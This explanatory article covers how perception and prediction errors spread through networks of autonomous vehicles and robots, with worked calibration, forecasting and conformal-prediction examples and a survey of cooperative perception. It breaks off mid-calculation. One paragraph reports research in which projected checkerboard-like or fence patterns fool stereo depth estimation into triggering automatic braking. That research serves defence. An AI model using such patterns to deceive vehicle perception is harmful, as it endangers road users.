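# How Perception and Prediction Errors Spread Through Networks of AI Agents

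## What agents perceive, predict and tell each other

Error propagation among AI agents is the process by which a mistake in one machine's picture of the world changes what other machines estimate, decide or do. The agents here are cars, drones and robots that move through shared space. Each contains learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. Examples are a neural network that finds cyclists in camera images and one that forecasts where a nearby car will be in three seconds. These components are usually right but sometimes wrong. If a machine works alone, the harm from a wrong output depends on what it does next, but the error can also reach other machines that watch it, receive its messages or drive behind it, even without an attacker.

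### One agent's loop

*To New Beginnings*, a survey from the Technical University of Munich (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception covers localisation (finding the machine's own position) and scene understanding (identifying surrounding objects, locating them and predicting where they will go). If we split scene understanding into its parts and add a radio, we get a loop of seven steps that the machine repeats continually.

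Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection then turns the data into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist" and a bounding box giving its position and size. Tracking links the boxes over time, so that a cyclist keeps the same identity number from one frame to the next. Trajectory prediction uses the tracks and context such as lanes and nearby traffic to forecast where each object will be over the next few seconds, usually with probabilities. The agent may then send other agents its sensor data, detections or intended path, and receive theirs. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid the forecast positions, and control turns the plan into steering and braking.

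Errors can feed back through the physical world. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that a robot's motion affects what it can observe next and how the agents around it react. A car that swerves around a nonexistent obstacle changes both its own view of the street and what the agents watching it see.

Of these steps, detection nearly always uses learned components. For tracking, many systems use a Kalman filter, a hand-designed procedure that extrapolates an object's motion and corrects the extrapolation with each new detection, while others learn to match objects by their look or movement. Stratil and colleagues report that learned methods dominate prediction because hand-written models of motion poorly capture how road users respond to one another. Planning and control can be learned or hand-designed. The slides for *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent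 Systems*, a project of Lars Lindemann and colleagues under the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, list modelling and control among the learned components, alongside detection and prediction.

Some developers train a single system to map sensor data directly to a driving plan. Stratil and colleagues give Wayve and NVIDIA as examples. Such a system may not produce an explicit list of objects, which makes its perception harder to check and presumably leaves it with less information to share with neighbouring agents.

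In the more traditional modular design, detection, tracking and prediction run in sequence, so a detection error carries through to the later steps. Useful context is also lost between modules, since a labeled box holds much less information than the image it came from. Errors can therefore spread even within a single car, and a message to another car adds another step to the sequence.

### The basic errors

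*EMPERROR* (2024), a model that generates realistic detector errors in order to stress-test planners, sorts those errors into missed objects, false objects and badly estimated boxes. Mistakes of class, tracking and prediction complete the set that matters here:

- Missed object: the detector returns nothing for a cyclist half hidden by a parked van.
- False object: steam from a manhole comes out as a pedestrian.
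- Wrong position: the box for a real cyclist sits 60 cm too close to the kerb.
- Wrong class: the detector labels a cyclist "pedestrian", and the predictor then expects walking pace.
- Swapped identity: two cyclists cross paths, the tracker exchanges their numbers, and each inherits the other's history.
- Wrong forecast: the predictor gives a high probability to the cyclist riding straight on, and she turns left.

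Delay has much the same effect as a position error. If a correct bounding box arrives half a second late, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s is already 2.5 m away from it.

These errors differ considerably in how they affect the car that makes them. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic signals and corrupted the information passing from perception to control in 9,661 of them. Missed detections, phantom objects, blind regions, angular drift and latency each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle, but the rise in collision odds was not statistically significant. The study covers one traffic scenario, and the errors could well rank differently on a motorway.

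Most errors in ordinary driving seem to be milder. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors by the effort they demand of a car: the speed it loses to a phantom object, the braking it needs for an object it missed, and the sideways acceleration it needs to steer clear. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose. These scores measure the effort of only one car, so they don't establish that most perception errors are harmless. A phantom that slightly slows the car that perceived it may demand more effort from a second car that receives it as fact and is heading straight for it.

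Any of these errors also comes with a degree of confidence. A component is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and overconfident if it states less uncertainty than its errors justify. When uncertainty is stated accurately, a planner can respond to it by slowing down, waiting or taking a wider path. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two prediction-and-planning pipelines in simulations where the car's actions changed what happened next. The pipeline that carried perception's uncertainty forward generalised better to complex scenarios. That is a good reason to build planners that rely on stated uncertainty, but such a planner may act less cautiously if the uncertainty it receives is understated.

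### Three graphs

To follow an error from one agent to the next, it helps to draw a graph with a dot for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent can affect another. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2025), a logic for stating requirements on groups of agents, uses separate graphs for communication, sensing, shared missions and distance. The arrows can be one-way, carry weights such as a sensor's reliability, and appear or vanish as the agents move. Following the spread of errors also takes more than one graph, and three interaction graphs matter for it.

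The sensing graph records which agents sense which others. An error can spread along it without any message being sent, because agents draw conclusions from each other's behaviour. For example, when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the car behind may reasonably infer that something is in the road.

The message graph records who sends information to whom. Errors spread through this graph in the data agents send, because the receiver uses the reported position in its own tracking or planning. The receiver often cannot see the place the report describes, so it has nothing to check the report against.

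The physical graph links one agent to another when the first agent's motion constrains or disturbs the second's. A car that stops suddenly forces the car behind it to stop, however good the second car's perception is. Two robots carrying a table affect each other through the table. Zhao and colleagues have no graph by this name. Their distance graph is the closest match, since agents usually need to be near each other to get in each other's way.

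The graphs can differ. Two cars on either side of a building can exchange messages while neither sees the other, and a car with a broken radio still has neighbours that must brake when it does. Zhao and colleagues want to be able to require, for example, that any two agents close together can either sense each other or communicate, which takes three of their graphs to express.

Often a single estimate draws on several links at once. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a robot that follows another computes a relative angle between them as

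α̂ = θ_follower − θ_leader − φ̂

where θ_follower is its own heading from an inertial sensor, θ_leader is the leader's heading, which arrives by radio, and φ̂ is a bearing that a neural network estimates from the camera image. An error of two degrees in any one term shifts the result by two degrees. The result alone does not reveal whether the fault lay with the radio message, the camera network or the follower's own sensor.

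### Cascades and collective safety

A cascade is a sequence in which one agent's error or failure raises the chance of error or failure in others. The second agent doesn't have to fail every time or repeat the first agent's mistake. For example, a position error in one car can cause the next car to brake hard and the car behind that to hit it.

A group can also fail together without a cascade. If ten cars run the same detector and it misses cyclists against low sun, all ten may miss the same cyclist, though no error passed between them. This is a common-mode error. It is a concern for fleets because detector errors, as *EMPERROR* notes, are particular to a model's architecture and weights and often depend on the scene. Cars with the same architecture and weights will therefore tend to make the same mistakes in the same scene. These errors need a different remedy from cascades, because cutting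 a message link can stop a cascade but doesn't fix a flaw in a shared detector.

A group of agents is collectively safe if the group as a whole causes no harm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for organisations that deploy language-model agents, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), adds that failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents. For example, an inspector could certify every car in a line as safe on the assumption that the car ahead brakes normally and that incoming reports can be taken at face value. Every certificate is correct until another agent violates one of those assumptions.

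Lindemann and colleagues give three reasons why safety is harder for networks of agents with learned components than for single agents. Each reason is only one line in the slides, so the explanations here are partly interpretation.

The uncertainty of learned components affects the structure of the network. If a drone's detector misses a neighbour, the sensing graph loses an arrow, and any safety argument that relied on that arrow no longer holds. An analyst therefore can't settle the network's structure before studying the errors.

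The agents' data also depend on one another. Many statistical guarantees assume that samples are independent, or at least interchangeable. Cars that react to each other violate this assumption, because what one car records depends on what the others did, and replacing one car's software changes everyone's data. According to the same slides, situations unlike the training data become both more likely and more severe in a group.

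The last reason is the number of possible states. If a car is described by four numbers (two for position, one each for speed and heading) and each number can take ten values, one car has 10⁴ possible states and ten cars have 10⁴⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

The slides also describe single learning-enabled agents as "fairly well understood", but say it remains unclear how to design safe networks of them. They present a research project, and its researchers have good reason to stress the gap they aim to fill. The claim about single agents seems too optimistic, since Shah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet characterised how sensitive a single car's planner is to miscalibrated predictions. The three reasons still hold, because none depends on the single-agent problem being solved.

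AI safety researchers study these problems as part of multi-agent risk. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list network effects among seven risk factors, including both error propagation and the correlated failures that follow when many agents run on a few similar models. They also warn that faults tolerable in one agent may compound across many. In a small experiment, they had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The prompts asked for changes of style, such as a version for teenagers, which makes some loss likely, so the same rate shouldn't be assumed elsewhere. Cars also differ from this experiment because their messages can include a number for their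 own uncertainty, and their errors can also spread through braking and steering.

### A cyclist behind a van

A small invented example illustrates most of the problem. Three cars are near a junction, and a cyclist is riding up the side street. A parked van hides her from car B, but car A has a clear view and sends B her position. B cannot check the report but uses it to plan its turn. Car C, which follows B, receives no message and cannot see the cyclist either.

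A's position reports are unbiased, and their error has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, which is not especially large. The problem is that A reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Describing perception by the statistics of its errors, rather than by how the detector works, is common in control engineering. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) does this for missed detections and measurement noise.

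Suppose B adds a safety margin of 0.6 m, twice the stated standard deviation, to the gap it would leave if it knew the cyclist's position exactly. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed. If the true standard deviation were 0.3 m, as stated, the cyclist would be nearer to B's path than reported by at least the whole margin about 2.3% of the time. Because the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, this happens about 16% of the time, seven times as often as B's planner allows for.

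On some of those occasions, B comes round the van, finds the cyclist closer than planned and brakes hard. C then has to stop in whatever distance it has left, and its risk of hitting B has gone up because of a number in a message it never received. A's error has spread to B along the message graph and then to C along the physical graph.

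## How one agent's perception error becomes a wrong forecast

Car A's report about the cyclist was mildly inaccurate and badly calibrated. Its position errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 m, but A stated 0.3 m. Engineers can fix either fault without fixing the other. A sharper camera might cut the errors to 0.4 m, but the stated 0.3 m would still be too low. Correcting the stated figure to 0.6 m would not make the positions more accurate, but B's safety margin would then match the actual errors.

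Understating uncertainty can cause problems before A sends anything. A's software uses the cyclist's recent positions to forecast where she will be in a few seconds, and small errors in those positions become large errors in the forecast.

### Measuring calibration

For detections, the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An engineer runs the detector on labelled images, sorts its boxes into bins by stated confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

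ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |correct_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector produces 600 boxes with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are correct, and 400 boxes with an average confidence of 60%, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This detector is overconfident when it is nearly sure and slightly underconfident when it isn't, and the absolute values keep those gaps from cancelling.

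A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object by more than some threshold, so a stricter threshold changes the expected calibration error (ECE) of the same detector. ECE also ignores missed objects, because a cyclist without a box has no confidence score to check.

For positions, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated region. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. A reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m, which gives an interval of ±0.59 m. The true standard deviation is 0.6 m, so that interval extends only 0.98 true standard deviations to each side. It contains the cyclist about 67% of the time, but B's planner assumes 95%.

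The same mistake has a larger effect in two dimensions. If A understates both the lengthwise and the sideways error by half, an ellipse meant to contain 95% of the true positions contains only about 53%.

Coverage means little without the size of the region, because a component could reach 95% by drawing enormous ellipses. For a trajectory, it also matters whether the 95% applies to each moment or to the whole path. A three-second forecast in half-second steps has six regions. If each region contains the cyclist 95% of the time, the chance that she stays inside all six could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how often misses at different steps occur in the same forecast.

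### From detection to forecast

Before A can forecast anything, its tracker has to combine the detections into an estimate of position and velocity. When a Kalman filter corrects its extrapolation with a new detection, it gives more weight to whichever has the smaller stated uncertainty, so an overconfident detector gets too much weight. Suppose the extrapolated position and the new detection both have a true standard deviation of 0.6 m, with independent errors, but the detection's stated standard deviation is 0.3 m. Equal weights would be correct and would give a combined standard deviation of 0.42 m. The filter instead gives the detection a weight of 80%. The detector's poor calibration therefore makes the combined estimate less accurate, with a true standard deviation of 0.49 m, and also overconfident, with a stated standard deviation of 0.27 m.

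Velocity matters even more, because its error grows with the forecast horizon. If the cyclist keeps a steady speed and direction, the forecast error after τ seconds is

error(τ) = position error + τ × velocity error

A velocity error of 0.5 m/s puts the forecast position off by 1.5 m after three seconds. Similarly, at 5 m/s, a heading error of 10° moves the three-second forecast 2.6 m sideways. The position error caused by an acceleration error grows with the square of the forecast horizon.

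Small position errors can cause large velocity errors because velocity is estimated from differences between positions. If A used only two detections half a second apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, its velocity estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.7 m/s, which would add an error of about 5 m to a position forecast three seconds ahead. The error would be much smaller with a longer history. If A instead fitted a straight line through five detections over two seconds, the standard deviation would be 0.46 m for the current position, 0.80 m one second ahead, 1.17 m two seconds ahead and 1.54 m three seconds ahead.

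If A's software runs the same calculation with the stated 0.3 m, each of those figures is half as large. Coverage stays at 67%, but the missing uncertainty grows from 0.23 m now to 0.77 m at three seconds.

This calculation assumes that each detection's error is independent of the last. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, point out that real tracking errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, partly because filters carry their past estimates forward. A constant offset doesn't affect the estimated velocity, because it shifts every position equally, but a drift does. If the box slides along the cyclist at 0.3 m/s as she emerges from behind the van, the estimated velocity is wrong by 0.3 m/s. The positions still form a neat line, so the track shows no sign of the drift.

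Matching a real detection to a false one can also split a track into fragments, as *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes. The latest fragment has little history, so the predictor has to guess the velocity from very few points.

One study measured how perception errors affect forecasts, using nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second driving sequences. Its predictors used two seconds of history to forecast vehicles' positions three seconds ahead. At test time, the histories always came from a real detector and tracker. A predictor trained on perfect, human-annotated histories had an average final error of 148.8, apparently in centimetres. The same predictor trained on tracked histories had an error of 118.5. On curved paths, the errors were 359.9 and 290.6. These figures exclude objects that the detector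 missed entirely, which is the most serious kind of error.

### A guess passed on as fact

Many trackers calculate how uncertain their estimates are, but most predictors never receive that information. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that perception in a modular system typically passes on only the most likely state of each object, meaning one position, one velocity and one heading. The predictor then forecasts what could happen from exactly that state.

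The law of total variance shows what goes missing. It splits the uncertainty about the future into two parts:

Var(future) = average of Var(future | current state) + Var(average future | current state)

The first term is how much the cyclist's path could vary even if we knew her current state exactly, because she might speed up, slow down or turn. The second term is how much the expected path shifts across the states she could be in now. A predictor that receives a single state and treats it as exact can calculate only the first.

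Suppose her own choices give her position at three seconds a standard deviation of 1.0 m. Adding the 1.54 m from the fitted line gives a total of 1.84 m, because the variances of independent errors add. A predictor that leaves out the tracking uncertainty gives 1.0 m, and its 95% interval contains her only about 71% of the time. This would happen even if A's detector reported its uncertainty perfectly, because the handover discards that report.

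Training on tracked histories can partly make up for this, because the predictor can learn how large tracking errors usually are. But if it receives only coordinates, it still can't distinguish a good track from a bad one. It will probably overestimate the uncertainty for a cyclist in plain view and underestimate it for one half hidden by a van.

Ivanovic and colleagues argue that treating perception as certain contributed to two deaths, one in a Tesla crash and the other in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated vehicle still in development hit a pedestrian. Crashes have several causes, so the size of that contribution is hard to quantify.

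Like position and velocity, an object's class often loses its uncertainty before it reaches the predictor. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that predictors tend to receive only the most likely class, so an object that is 55% bicycle and 45% motorcycle arrives as a bicycle. Most predictors also ignore how likely it is that the object exists. The survey treats this as an open problem, although there has been more progress with maps. In one study it reviews, adding the uncertainty of a map built on the move made forecasts up to 15% more accurate.

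Benchmarks have probably slowed progress here. According to Wang and colleagues, they usually supply perfect histories, so a predictor can rank highly without being tested on tracking errors.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Giving the predictor the tracker's uncertainty as an extra input isn't always enough to widen its forecasts. When Ivanovic and colleagues tried this in 2021 with Trajectron++, an existing neural network that forecasts the motion of pedestrians and vehicles, the forecasts remained about as narrow as before.

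They blame the training objective. Trajectron++ is trained to maximise the log-probability it assigns to what actually happened. For any single example, the best possible forecast is an infinitely narrow spike on the true position, so the objective encourages overconfidence. This explanation seems incomplete to me.

Over many examples, the training objective heavily penalises narrow forecasts that miss, so it should favour a realistic spread. Overfitting is a likelier cause of forecasts that are too narrow. A network that has partly memorised its training examples can make narrow forecasts on them that are still accurate, but its narrow forecasts on new examples then miss.

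Whatever the cause, they addressed it by adding a second training term that penalises the distance between the forecast and a bell curve centred on the true future position, whose width is taken from the tracker's output. They tested the method on nuScenes twice, once with tracks that a filter produced from human annotations and once with tracks from a real detector and tracker. The table gives the share of true vehicle positions that fell inside the forecast regions at three seconds, calculated from their reported coverage gaps.

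| Share the region should hold | Trajectron++, annotated tracks | New method, annotated tracks | Trajectron++, real tracks | New method, real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 27% | 40% | 4% | 36% |
| 86% | 45% | 57% | 15% | 55% |
| 99% | 53% | 62% | 21% | 67% |

With real tracks, the Trajectron++ region that should contain 86% of outcomes contained 15%. The new method improved this considerably and cut the average final error from 3.66 m to 3.09 m. But it was still badly overconfident, because a region that should miss 1% of outcomes missed a third of them. A planner that relied on that region would take far more risk than it had allowed for.

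A version trained only on the new term came much closer to the intended coverage on the wider regions. Those meant to contain 86% and 99% of outcomes contained about 86% and 95%. However, the region meant to contain 39% contained 66%. Some forecasts also strayed into other lanes or across pavements, so good coverage at one level doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast.

Another problem is that the extra term trains the predictor to match the tracker's reported uncertainty, which can be wrong. If the tracker reports 0.3 m and the true value is 0.6 m, the predictor learns to reproduce the underestimate.

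Da Silva Martins and colleagues took up the problem again in 2026, for pedestrians filmed by surveillance cameras. They replace each observed position with a bell curve whose width reflects two things that can go wrong in tracking. The detector may have put the box in slightly the wrong place, and the tracker may have matched the person to the wrong box. For every box that could plausibly belong to the track, their method calculates a weight w_k from how well it matches, and then combines the boxes using the law of total variance:

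Σ_total = Σ_k w_k Σ_k + Σ_k w_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

Here μ_k is the position of box k, the matrix Σ_k describes its position uncertainty, and μ is the weighted average position. Suppose two boxes are 2 m apart, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 m each. Along the line between them, position uncertainty contributes a variance of 0.09 and the ambiguous match contributes 0.84. The combined standard deviation is 0.96 m, more than three times that of either box alone. One drawback is that the average position lies between the boxes, where there may be nobody.

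They also simulate tracking errors during training, using a random process in which each error carries over most of the previous one:

n_{t+1} = n_t − θ n_t Δt + σ √Δt ξ_t

The term with θ pulls the error slowly back towards zero, and ξ_t is a fresh random disturbance. The values of σ come from the errors of a real tracker, so some simulated pedestrians are harder to follow than others. The predictor also learns to match the average forecast of a "teacher" network that is given perfect histories. It does not learn to match the teacher's confidence, because the teacher's inputs contain no tracking errors.

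They trained three existing predictors in several ways and tested them on real tracker output from two datasets, plus a third with simulated detections. These are the results for one predictor, SingularTrajectory, on footage of a street in Oxford:

| Training | Final error, best of 20 forecasts | Coverage of 95% region | Area of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect histories | 1.46 m | 75% | 5.6 m² |
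| Perfect histories, with tracks smoothed by a Kalman filter at test time | 1.25 m | 70% | 3.4 m² |
| Real tracker output | 1.15 m | 86% | 6.4 m² |
| Simulated tracking errors | 1.02 m | 94% | 8.3 m² |
| Simulated tracking errors and a teacher | 0.89 m | 95% | 7.0 m² |

Smoothing the tracks made the forecasts more accurate but less well calibrated. The same happened in four of the six combinations of predictor and dataset that used real tracker output, which is a good reason to measure accuracy and calibration separately. Training with persistent errors also helped more than training with independent errors, which reduced this predictor's final error only to 1.15 m.

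All five rows use the same uncertainty-aware inputs, so the differences between them come from the training and the smoothing. A separate comparison found that uncertainty-aware inputs helped all three predictors. Zhang and colleagues also cut their error by about 30 by switching to tracked histories, and by another 4 with their two mechanisms for handling uncertain matches. Much of the benefit seems to come from training predictors on the kind of mistakes they will receive as input.

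The 2026 results have limits too. Scoring the best of 20 forecasts is generous, because a planner doesn't know in advance which one will turn out best. The same pedestrians could also appear in both the training and test footage. The method doesn't handle missing detections or recover from completed identity swaps. It estimates position uncertainty with a rough rule based on box size and the detector's confidence score, so if the score is too high, the stated uncertainty will be too small.

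### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Passing an uncertainty estimate from perception to forecasting helps only if the estimate is roughly accurate. Learned components often give their least accurate estimates on inputs unlike their training data, where accurate ones would be most useful.

A classifier can be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training data, partly because of how it calculates confidence. It gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. If the training data included no mobility scooters, a person riding one may still strongly match a few features of cyclists, such as wheels and a seated rider. That can produce a large gap and a high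 percentage for "cyclist", which doesn't reflect how few similar examples the classifier was trained on.

The usual training objective makes this worse because it keeps rewarding a higher percentage for the right answer even after the network has chosen it. A large network can therefore push its confidence on the training images towards 100%.

Components that output a standard deviation have a similar weakness. They learn how large the errors were in different kinds of training scenes and extrapolate to new kinds. A network can learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the data) well and still give no sign of epistemic uncertainty (ignorance from a lack of data). Training several networks and checking whether their outputs differ helps, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

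Familiar objects can cause trouble as well. Stereo cameras estimate depth by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it has shifted between them:

depth = focal length × distance between cameras / shift

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that any error in matching points between the two camera images directly causes an error in depth. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 m apart. A striped surface 20 m away shifts by 15 pixels between the images. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches each stripe to its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 20 pixels and a depth of 15 m. A mismatch in the other direction gives a shift of 10 pixels and a depth of 30 m.

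Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found that simple visual patterns can trick several sensors, hand-written algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Attackers could exploit this error, but Rampazzi stresses that ordinary patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can also cause it.

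The university's account doesn't give the systems' confidence in these wrong depths, but it was probably high. According to *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025), a blank surface offers only poor matches, while a repeating pattern offers several equally good ones. A confidence score based only on the quality of the best match would therefore be low for the blank wall but high for the fence. Comparing the best match with the second best would reveal the ambiguity. Rampazzi's group developed a defence that recognises repeated patterns and stops hand-written algorithms from settling on a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

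### Conformal prediction

Engineers can't anticipate every fence, so it would help to have a way of correcting stated uncertainty without knowing why it is wrong. Conformal prediction does this by measuring a component's past errors. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside cases that played no part in training, with known true outcomes.
2. Run the component on each case and record its error, such as the distance between the forecast and the true position.
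3. Sort the n errors and pick the one in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. Around each new forecast, draw a region of radius q.

With 99 cases and a target of 95%, q is the 95th smallest error. This guarantees that a new true position falls inside the region with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee holds for any component, however poor, and doesn't require normally distributed errors.

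If the new case differs from the 99 old ones only by chance, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than q.

This works when the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probability of the whole collection. Independent cases drawn from the same conditions are exchangeable. Successive frames of one cyclist generally aren't exchangeable with a frame of a new cyclist, because frames of the same cyclist are more alike, so using one frame from each encounter is safer.

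For car A, the procedure would roughly double the interval, from the stated ±0.59 m to about ±1.2 m, because the 95th smallest of 99 sideways errors would be about 1.2 m. A common refinement is to divide each error by the component's stated standard deviation before sorting. The cutoff is then about 3.9, so A multiplies each stated standard deviation by 3.9 instead of 1.96. This gives the same ±1.2 m here, but the interval will be wider when A states more uncertainty and narrower when it states less.

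To cover a whole trajectory, an engineer can rank paths by the largest error along each one, or split the 5% failure rate across the time steps. With six steps, splitting the rate means each region must hold more than 99% of outcomes, which requires at least 119 held-out cases.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for a dangerous group. If 90% of cyclists are in plain view and coverage for them is 99%, coverage for the remaining 10% could be as low as 59% and the total would still be 95%. Engineers can calibrate separately for hidden cyclists if they have enough examples and can recognise the situation on the road. The 95% is also an average over the random choice of which cases they set aside. With 99 cases, actual coverage will typically be within about two percentage points of the target. None of this helps with a cyclist the detector missed, because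 there is no forecast to draw a region around.

Exchangeability is the harder problem in practice. Rain, a new city or an update to the detector can violate it, and so can other agents that change their behaviour in response to A's. If A's engineers collected their held-out cases in summer, low winter sun could make the errors much larger, while the regions would stay the same size and still be labelled "95%".

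## What is lost when one agent tells another what it saw

When car A sends its estimate of the cyclist to car B, the message leaves out most of what A's sensors recorded. Errors in position and timing can also shift the estimate, and B may trust it too much. This exchange is an example of cooperative perception, in which agents share sensor data or results so that each sees more than its own sensors show. Information loss is how much less the receiver could work out about the true state of the world than the sender could.

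### Raw data, features or detections

An agent can send its raw sensor data, the features its neural network calculates from that data, or its finished detections. Features usually form a map seen from above, with a list of numbers for each grid cell. In Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner's *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026), the map has 100 by 252 cells with 64 numbers each, or 6.45 MB per message at four bytes per number. A finished detection needs only about eight numbers: three for position, three for size, one for heading and one for class. Fifty detections take up 1.6 kB, about 1/4,000 the size of that map.

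*Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (Hao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares all three options on a simulated dataset in which four drones watch a road junction from about 50 m up and forecast how the traffic below will move. The score is the area that forecast and truth share, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

| What the drones send | What it keeps | What it discards | Approximate data rate | Score |
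|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0.326 |
| Camera images | Everything the camera recorded | Nothing | 1,000 Mbit/s | 0.545 |
| Learned features | Patterns that helped in training, including faint signs of half-hidden objects | Detail that didn't help in training | 100 Mbit/s | 0.443 to 0.540 |
| Finished outputs | The objects found and where they are | The evidence for them, and anything too faint to report | 0.01 Mbit/s | 0.514 to 0.535 |

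Every kind of sharing helped, and sharing finished outputs did almost as well as sharing images, with about one hundred-thousandth of the data. The 0.535 result is from UCP, the researchers' own method, which sends uncertainty estimates along with the outputs.

Sharing raw data had a much larger advantage on AGC-Drive, a set of real recordings from one drone and two vehicles. It scored 58.2 in average precision, compared with 36.2 for UCP and 26.6 for simply merging detections. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A drone and a car see a street from very different angles, which may make the discarded detail more valuable.

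A list of detections also leaves out where the sender looked and found nothing. If A sends no box for the side street, B can't tell whether the street is empty or A had no view of it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UECP* that a well-scanned patch of empty road is reliable evidence of absence, which helps a receiver reject false objects. Raw data and features can preserve that evidence.

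Features also have a drawback, because the receiver must be able to interpret them. Two networks with different designs or sensors represent the same car with different numbers. *GT-Space* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2026) addresses this with a common format. It encodes the true positions, sizes and classes of labelled objects as a feature map, then trains a small adapter for each agent to convert that agent's features to match this map. A new agent needs only its own adapter, instead of one for every possible partner.

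They tested four agents, two with lidar and two with cameras. These are the average precision scores, on simulated driving scenes and on real recordings from roadside sensors at a junction:

| Agent | Simulated, alone | Simulated, sharing | Real, alone | Real, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar 1 | 73.8 | 89.2 | 44.1 | 47.7 |
| Lidar 2 | 74.4 | 89.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 |
| Camera 1 | 40.2 | 86.7 | 23.1 | 34.9 |
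| Camera 2 | 39.6 | 85.9 | 22.8 | 35.1 |

The agents with the weaker sensors gained the most, and all the gains were much smaller on real data. The common format's target map contains only labelled objects, so training does little to make an adapter preserve anything the labels don't cover, such as a fallen branch.

### The data processing inequality

A's report about the cyclist shows the main ways information is lost. It omits that she is looking over her shoulder, which A's camera recorded and which could have warned B that she is about to turn. It distorts her position, with errors of 0.6 m, and overstates A's confidence by giving the error as 0.3 m. More bandwidth would help only with the omission.

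Information theory gives a way to measure the first two losses. Let X be the true state of the world and M a message about it. The mutual information between them is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before the message arrives and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question whose two answers were equally likely.

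Suppose someone processes M into a second message Y, without looking at the world again. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

The inequality means that processing a message cannot add information about the world that the message didn't already contain. If A's detector discards a faint trace of a second cyclist, B cannot recover the trace from A's list of boxes. B may still find the second cyclist with its own camera, because the inequality limits only what B can learn through A.

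Finished outputs can still score higher than the images they came from. On a second measure, which judges whole video sequences, UCP scored 0.470 and image sharing 0.459. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns only the information a message contains. Images contain more information, but the score also depends on how much of it the receiver's network uses.

### A relay of yes/no reports

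Suppose several cars in a row pass back the answer to one question: is the side street clear? Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each hop independently gets the answer wrong 10% of the time, including the first, where a car looks at the street. After n hops, the probability that the answer is wrong is

e_n = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 2

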